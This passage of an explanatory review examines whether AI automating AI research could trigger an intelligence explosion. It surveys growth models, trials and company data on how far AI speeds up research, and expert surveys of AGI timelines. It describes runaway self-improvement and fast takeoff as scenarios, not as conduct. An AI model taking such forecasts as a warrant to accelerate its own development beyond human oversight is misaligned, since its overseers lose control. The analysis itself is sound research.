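The second row doubles the estimate. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of two as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. With 1.7 and the other steps unchanged, the final estimate is almost exactly one. Without the adjustment, it is 0.6. A moderate change to one judgement can therefore determine whether the model predicts acceleration.

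Their headline result depends less on the returns than one might expect. They simulate what happens after a company gets AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to be only about eight times as fast at first, with a range from two to 32, because experiments still take computing power and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. They put the probability that at least three years of AI progress then happens within one year at about 60%, and the probability of at least ten years' progress at about 20%.

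If the pace stayed at eight times normal for a year, the company would make eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so this equals four years of total progress, which is more than three. At their median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed therefore comes from the initial jump, and the result would still hold if returns were exactly one. Returns well below one would weaken the result more, because the pace would fall during the year.

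Ho and Whitfill doubt that the existing data can settle the question. When they estimated the returns for language models, they measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. But language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a method from computer vision for linking the layers of a network. Measuring only AI companies' spending has the same fault, because the companies use academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than that spending, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns.

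They also think the standard equation may not hold at the speeds in question. Economists designed it for an economy whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year. With an enormous number of researchers, it predicts enormous progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time to run. As Ord also observes, the equation counts researchers without accounting for how good they are.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

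Tadepalli built his October 2026 model to deal with this last problem. He points out that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

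The model holds human staff and computing power fixed. Research needs every kind of task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the extra work helps. It doesn't help at all when σ is zero, and it helps more as σ approaches one.

Suppose that efficiency improves without limit but capability doesn't. People still have to do the remaining tasks, and the most that research can speed up is

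(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do. When AI does 90% of the tasks and σ is zero, this gives the same tenfold limit as for research done in sequence. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the limit is about 370-fold. People's tasks hold research back in both cases, but much later in the second.

Suppose instead that capability improves but efficiency doesn't. AI can attempt more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across them, so the population of AI researchers doesn't grow as it would with efficiency gains. If that computing power does as much work as the human staff, total research can at most double, even if AI learns to do every task.

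An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed one:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

λ and β are again the exponents for duplicated work and harder ideas. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The smaller ratio eventually determines the pace.

Nobody can observe these exponents directly, but under steady growth each ratio equals a ratio of growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, which is barely enough.

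Capability returns take more steps to estimate, because no one has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023 and attributes 46% of it (in logarithms) to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share by about 69% a year. After allowing for σ and staff growth, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

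The 60% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, which METR chose to test AI, not to represent how researchers spend their time. Including every task longer than one hour lowers the figure to about 30% and reduces capability returns to about 1.4. That would still be enough for an explosion, but if σ were also zero, capability returns would be only about 0.5.

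To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it "is not the probability" of an explosion. Wider or narrower ranges would give another figure. He thinks a more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws, which doesn't depend on whether either ratio exceeds one.

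The model leaves out computing power for training and experiments. It also leaves out AI that is better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study, except as a gain in efficiency on a task people already do. Because it always leaves some tasks to people, it can't describe research that AI has fully automated. The first omission makes an explosion look more likely and the other two probably make it look less likely, so we can't tell from them whether the 49% is too high or too low.

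### Can researchers replace computing power?

An AI company could have a million AI researchers and still lack the computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Careful researchers can design better experiments, choose the most promising ones and run them on small models. But some ideas may need large, expensive tests no matter how much thought goes into them.

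They also measure this with an elasticity of substitution, but theirs is between labour and computing power, while Tadepalli's is between research tasks. The condition for an explosion depends on it. The last column below applies their conditions to the returns of 1.89 for language models, with computing power making up two-thirds of research spending:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With returns of 1.89 |
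|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Returns exceed 1 | 1.89, so it occurs |
| Exactly 1 | Returns times labour's share exceed 1 | 0.63, so it doesn't |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find, not harder | It almost certainly doesn't |

In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill correct their estimates by dividing them all by three, which puts each central estimate below one. In the bottom row, a shortage of computing power eventually limits what any number of researchers can achieve. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, in which case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

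One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff is based on how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the two are easy to swap, companies should respond by using much more computing power per employee, and these four did. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion possible.

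But the experiments also got bigger. If a company has ten times as much computing power for research, but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu's other version counts these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. By this measure, each experiment became more expensive relative to staff, and companies kept paying. The estimate is now −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

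The count of experiments seems to describe AI research better, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. But the data behind it are much worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Their estimated number of frontier experiments therefore hardly varies, and the data are of little use for estimating how companies respond when it does. They also had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Neither estimate should carry much weight, and the gap between them mainly reflects how little anyone knows about this input.

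The number of useful experiments could also grow. If AI researchers could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size as they now learn from a full-scale test, they could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same computers. To get their result, Whitfill and Wu assume that AI will be no better than people at learning from smaller models.

A bottleneck also limits the speed of progress, but it may still allow a large acceleration. In one example from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the elasticity is about 0.83, which makes labour and computing power mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30 times. That limit rules out an infinite explosion, but ten years of software progress would still take only four months.

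### The AI Futures Model

The models described so far address whether progress would accelerate. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when, using a model that runs from the present to the Automated Coder, then to an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally to superintelligence. The inputs include the growth of computing power and human labour, how much of the coding AI can do, and AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try.

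The group originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be. But people disagree about what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and how sharply the trend will bend upwards, and small differences in these assumptions change the forecast date a lot. In the summer of 2026 the group added two alternatives, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three measures. Uplift gets the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

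A simple version needs only three numbers. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The model tracks growth in the excess over 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a required uplift of 20, and an excess that doubles every five months. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings bring it to 16 in 20 months, and it reaches 19 about a month later. Starting from the summer of 2026, that would be the spring of 2028.

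Changing one number at a time shows how firm that date is:

| Change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 |
| Uplift at the start is 1.2 | 33 |

The requirement is the most speculative of the three numbers, but raising it by 60% delays the milestone by less than four months, because the excess would be growing so fast by then. Present uplift matters more, although companies could measure it now. In the full model, the growth rate rises as AI nears the milestone, so growth is not a simple exponential throughout.

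The same update made takeoff somewhat slower. The earlier version assumed that AI benefits from a better algorithm as soon as researchers find it, but in practice a company often has to train a new model first. Including this delay, which is Ord's generation time, reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden tried a similar change in their own model, and their main conclusion still held.

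The group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Kokotajlo took the full model's date for the Automated Coder and moved it one month earlier. His median for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. He was somewhat more confident because the three methods produced nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced its choices. The agreement is therefore weak evidence, much like the agreement between Turchin's dates.

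Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland expects the milestones later because he allows extra time for shortages of training data and unnoticed mistakes in the model. He also allowed extra time with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar coding milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth. When a reader remarked that his and Kokotajlo's dates had not converged as the events came nearer, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

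Brendan Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He got 70% and nearly 90% from the model but thought those figures too confident. He also adds a 25% chance that unknown delays make the step from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI take at least six months, because real research has more stages than any model includes. However, he and Lifland both think the model makes slow takeoffs too likely, because it leaves out AI that speeds up the design and production of chips.

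### Which inputs drive the disagreement

Of the six inputs to Tadepalli's model, efficiency growth matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing the other five would remove 24%. An explosion happened in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

His four sources for this input differ more than tenfold. The price of running openly available models suggests that better algorithms make AI about 3.2 times as efficient each year. That estimate alone would give returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without particular inventions. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but about 2,700-fold of it came from changes that help only with more computing power. The remaining 2.6-fold gain would give returns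 of about 0.1. Tadepalli's 1.07 is a weighted compromise between sources that imply opposite conclusions.

The dispute over experiments is similar. Ho and Whitfill cut the returns by two-thirds to allow for fixed computing power, while Davidson and Houlden cut them by only a quarter. Davidson and Houlden reason that the number of full-scale experiments has not been growing, so past software progress did not depend on such growth. With the larger cut, their estimate would have been near 0.5 instead of 1.2. Their argument has some force, but it assumes that large experiments are the ones that matter, and the same assumption led Whitfill and Wu to find that labour can't replace them.

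Both disagreements are about how much of past software progress came from having more computers every year. This is hard to tell from historical data, because computing power grew throughout the period. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They concede that a realistic test of the largest models would cost as much as training one, so few organisations besides the leading AI companies could run it.

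## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Few organisations can run the experiments Ho and Whitfill propose, but measuring how much faster people work with AI is easier. The best-controlled studies cover programming, which is only part of AI research. The evidence closest to the research itself comes from AI companies, which choose what to release.

### Trials with random assignment

METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

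Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

Earlier trials had found gains, but some used simple artificial exercises and others counted lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can rise without more work being done, for instance if AI writes wordier code. Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomly choosing whether AI was allowed, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. However, their programmers knew their projects extremely well and worked to strict quality standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The slowdown may not apply to a researcher who needs a quick script in an unfamiliar area.

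METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results suggest a small speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

The bigger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by 80%. The true saving is 20%, but if the programmer holds back those two, the measured saving is only 5%. METR had also cut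 pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people drop out. METR thinks its estimates are likely too low, and the data are only very weak evidence of how much AI was helping by then.

One way around this is to let everyone use AI but vary the model. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study measures the gain from a better model, so the gain over having no AI could be much larger. It also covers only one task, and that task has an obvious measure of success.

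### Estimates of time saved

Without a comparison group, researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken unaided. Compared with the time people actually spent, these estimates implied that Claude Code reduced task time by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

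The estimates tend to be too high because people use AI for work they would never have done by hand. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart viewer in one hour instead of ten, but the viewer is worth no more than what the engineer normally produces in an hour. An estimate based on time saved would count this as a tenfold speedup, even though using AI produced no extra value.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to OpenAI's public code for Codex, its coding tool. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each accepted change, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for 41 core contributors by day:

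| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with at least 12 hours' estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

An engineer without AI can't do 24 hours' work in a day, so the last column is a sign that AI is helping. The starting figure of 2.0% comes from only two days, so the rise since late 2025 is more informative than the comparison with a year earlier. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the trend is more reliable than the level, provided the models' errors stayed about the same. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper bound on the time saved and doesn't claim that they prove AI was the cause.

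### Asking the people who use it

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their speed in the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

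Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most unnecessary work, such as building extra chart viewers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

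Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker, and two of them had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) criticised the survey behind the company's February risk report for its sample size, framing and lack of detail. Surveying 130 people fixes only the sample size, and a larger sample doesn't help if most people err in the same direction. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. The error needn't be the same for different people using much better tools, but an error of that size is clearly possible.

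### What Anthropic counts

The company's research institute released more internal data in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

The first figure measures the share of code that AI writes. A company could reach 80% without saving time if checking the AI's code took as long as writing it by hand. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude check proposed changes as well, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

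The eightfold increase in lines of code is better evidence of speed, but Anthropic says it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the size of the overstatement. In METR's first trial, programmers with access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Using a middle value of 1.83, eight times as many lines represents about 4.4 times as much working code. Some of that code may also be of little use. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method just to check one result.

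But wordiness can't easily explain the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test: speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is still sound, and it shows that AI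 has overtaken people at improving a program when success can be measured by timing it.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast, those 40 hours become 10 and the project takes 70 hours, so it is only about 1.43 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 60 hours, so faster coding alone could make it at most about 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

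The calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. In practice, when code becomes cheap, researchers can use more of it, perhaps by running a thorough automated search where they would once have thought hard about which option to try. Kwa considers a standard economic formula that allows this kind of substitution. In it, the gain in research equals the gain in code output raised to the power of coding's original share of the time. With a share of 40%, the two assumptions give:

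| Speed-up in coding | Research speed-up, fixed mix of work | Research speed-up, flexible mix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 4 times | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| 8 times | 1.54 | 2.30 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | Unlimited |

Anthropic's own data are evidence against a completely fixed mix. If each project needed as much code as before, total code could grow only as fast as the number of projects, to at most 1.67 times its earlier level. The eightfold rise means that either researchers are using code differently or many of the new lines aren't worth much. Kwa assumes that coding originally took half of researchers' time, which gives a 2.83-fold gain. He lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for wordy and barely useful code, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

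Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall rate of progress is proportional to researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power is unchanged, researchers who are 2.83 times as fast make progress 1.77 times as fast, and researchers who are 1.43 times as fast make progress 1.22 times as fast. Researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of progress.

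By this rule, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll would more than double the pace of progress. Yet in April 2026 the company said that AI's effect was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and that most of it was in engineering rather than research judgement. The difference could be explained if the staff overestimated their gain by about as much as METR's programmers did, since a 2.7-fold gain gives a pace of about 1.7 times normal. The exponents could also be wrong, since both are guesses.

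### Choosing what to study

AI does well at research when people supply the question and a way to score the answer. In April 2026 Anthropic described a group of Claude agents that studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed all the experiments. The agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

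AI's research ability is harder to test when the work has no score. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test is good evidence that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than people overall.

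The most realistic test gave agents whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave them the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days to work and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors firmly rejected both results. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a design had flaws and were slow to abandon dead ends. A second model failed in the same ways. Two projects are a very small sample, but the failures resemble those in Epoch AI's test on its own work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the same researchers argue that success on easily checked tasks has led people to think full automation is closer than it is.

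Later results are similar. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor at checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concluded that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Progress may be further along inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on the company's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

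AI may greatly speed up AI research even if it is bad at choosing research directions. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If choosing directions took only 5% of researchers' time and AI did the rest instantly, research could go 20 times as fast. The argument is reasonable for labour, but it leaves out the computing power that an AI with weak judgement could waste on badly chosen experiments.

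### Has progress accelerated?

If AI were speeding up research a great deal, AI models should be improving faster than before. METR investigated this at Anthropic over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

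Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Lewis objects that points on such an index may not represent equal amounts of ability. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where AI was already known to be improving fastest.

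Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that progress at Anthropic has accelerated on tasks a computer can check, but nobody has shown a comparable acceleration in judgement and other open-ended work.

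The cause is less certain, but METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. This is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's calculation, but both figures involve so much guesswork that their agreement is little evidence that either is right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But METR thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

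A better training method can speed up AI progress even if AI did none of the research that produced it. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The cause of an acceleration matters because a gain from a better training method may not continue, whereas a gain from AI doing research could grow as the AI improves.

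In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

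A company could better test whether AI causes faster research by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the rest. If those teams made faster progress on projects fixed in advance, differences in staff, computing power or training methods would be unlikely to explain it. But few companies would willingly slow down half their researchers for a month while competing with others. An easier substitute would be to collect monthly data on each company's computing power, staffing, AI use and internal model scores, which would show whether progress speeds up soon after staff get a better model.

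Most data on how much AI speeds up AI research are still secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other AI developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and recommends collecting the existing indicators more systematically.

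## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say

Companies keep much of their evidence about automated AI research private, so several groups have asked informed people what they expect. In most surveys, respondents estimate when AI will match people, and in a few they also estimate how quickly AI would improve after that. Between 2016 and 2023, the median predicted date moved 14 years earlier, while opinion about the speed of later improvement hardly changed.

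### Dates from 2009 to 2023

| Survey | Respondents | What AI has to do | Date of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Science worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 | 36 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | About 27–37 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
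| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 | 24 |

The first two surveys are hard to compare with other surveys because they used different definitions and mixed AI specialists with philosophers and AGI enthusiasts. The other three surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), these three asked nearly identical questions, so they give the best record of how opinion changed.

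In 2021 Turchin saw a slight drift towards later dates, which he attributed to experts noticing that AI had not arrived in the 2010s. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, most likely because ChatGPT came out in between. The 2023 survey also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the change may come from who answered.

### Tasks or occupations?

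Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date for this was 2116, 69 years later than for every task.

The two answers contradict each other, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Different randomly chosen researchers answered each question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. One plausible cause of the contradiction is that the occupations question first made people think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is harder to say that AI will do a specific job, such as a surgeon's, than to say it will do "every task".

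Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. Some respondents named the year by which AI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, while others gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023. The trend is still more trustworthy than any single date, because the surveys used the same mix of wordings each time.

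### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The newest survey in Grace's series dates from December 2024 but came out only in autumn 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the thousand or so researchers surveyed gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Despite the distant median date, half of the researchers surveyed in late 2024 put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In a survey that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI.

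More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others regularly since June 2025. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events. Its members take the work seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

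In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system had to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

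These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that "AGI by 2050" overstates what the typical expert believes.

This date is poor evidence that experts have become more sceptical, even though it is later than the 2023 survey's 2047 and the panel's AGI need not do any physical work. The panel includes many people who don't build AI, and its members had to predict when a majority would agree, which could lag behind the technology. When asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040, they gave slightly higher forecasts than nine months earlier. Superforecasters have raised their estimates more. In a 2022 tournament they gave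 AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050, while their 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047, though under a different definition.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website open to anyone, are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 these forecasts had moved to about five years away, even for definitions that include robotics. The earliest dates come from individuals. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027. We can't tell from a headline of this kind how many experts hold this view.

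The institute initially reported that its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The panel had actually estimated what *share of its members* would choose that scenario as the closest match. A forecaster could answer 23% because they are certain that 23 in every 100 members will choose it, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will, and only in the second case do they think a majority might. The institute changed its wording after a reader pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

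### Speed after human level

Müller and Bostrom asked people how soon machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions once human-level AI existed. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2016, and the median researcher gave 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. The typical respondent therefore thought a fast takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, was unlikely and expected the transition to take years or decades.

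In the same surveys, researchers assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2016, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance and 50% thought it unlikely. About half also gave it at least an even chance in 2022 and 2023.

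These answers seem to imply faster progress than the 10% probability of superintelligence within two years, but the questions start from different points. Human-level AI in these surveys means AI that does *every* task better than people. AI might automate AI research long before it could cook or repair a roof. Much of the acceleration would then be over before the survey's two years began, so a low probability for those two years is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

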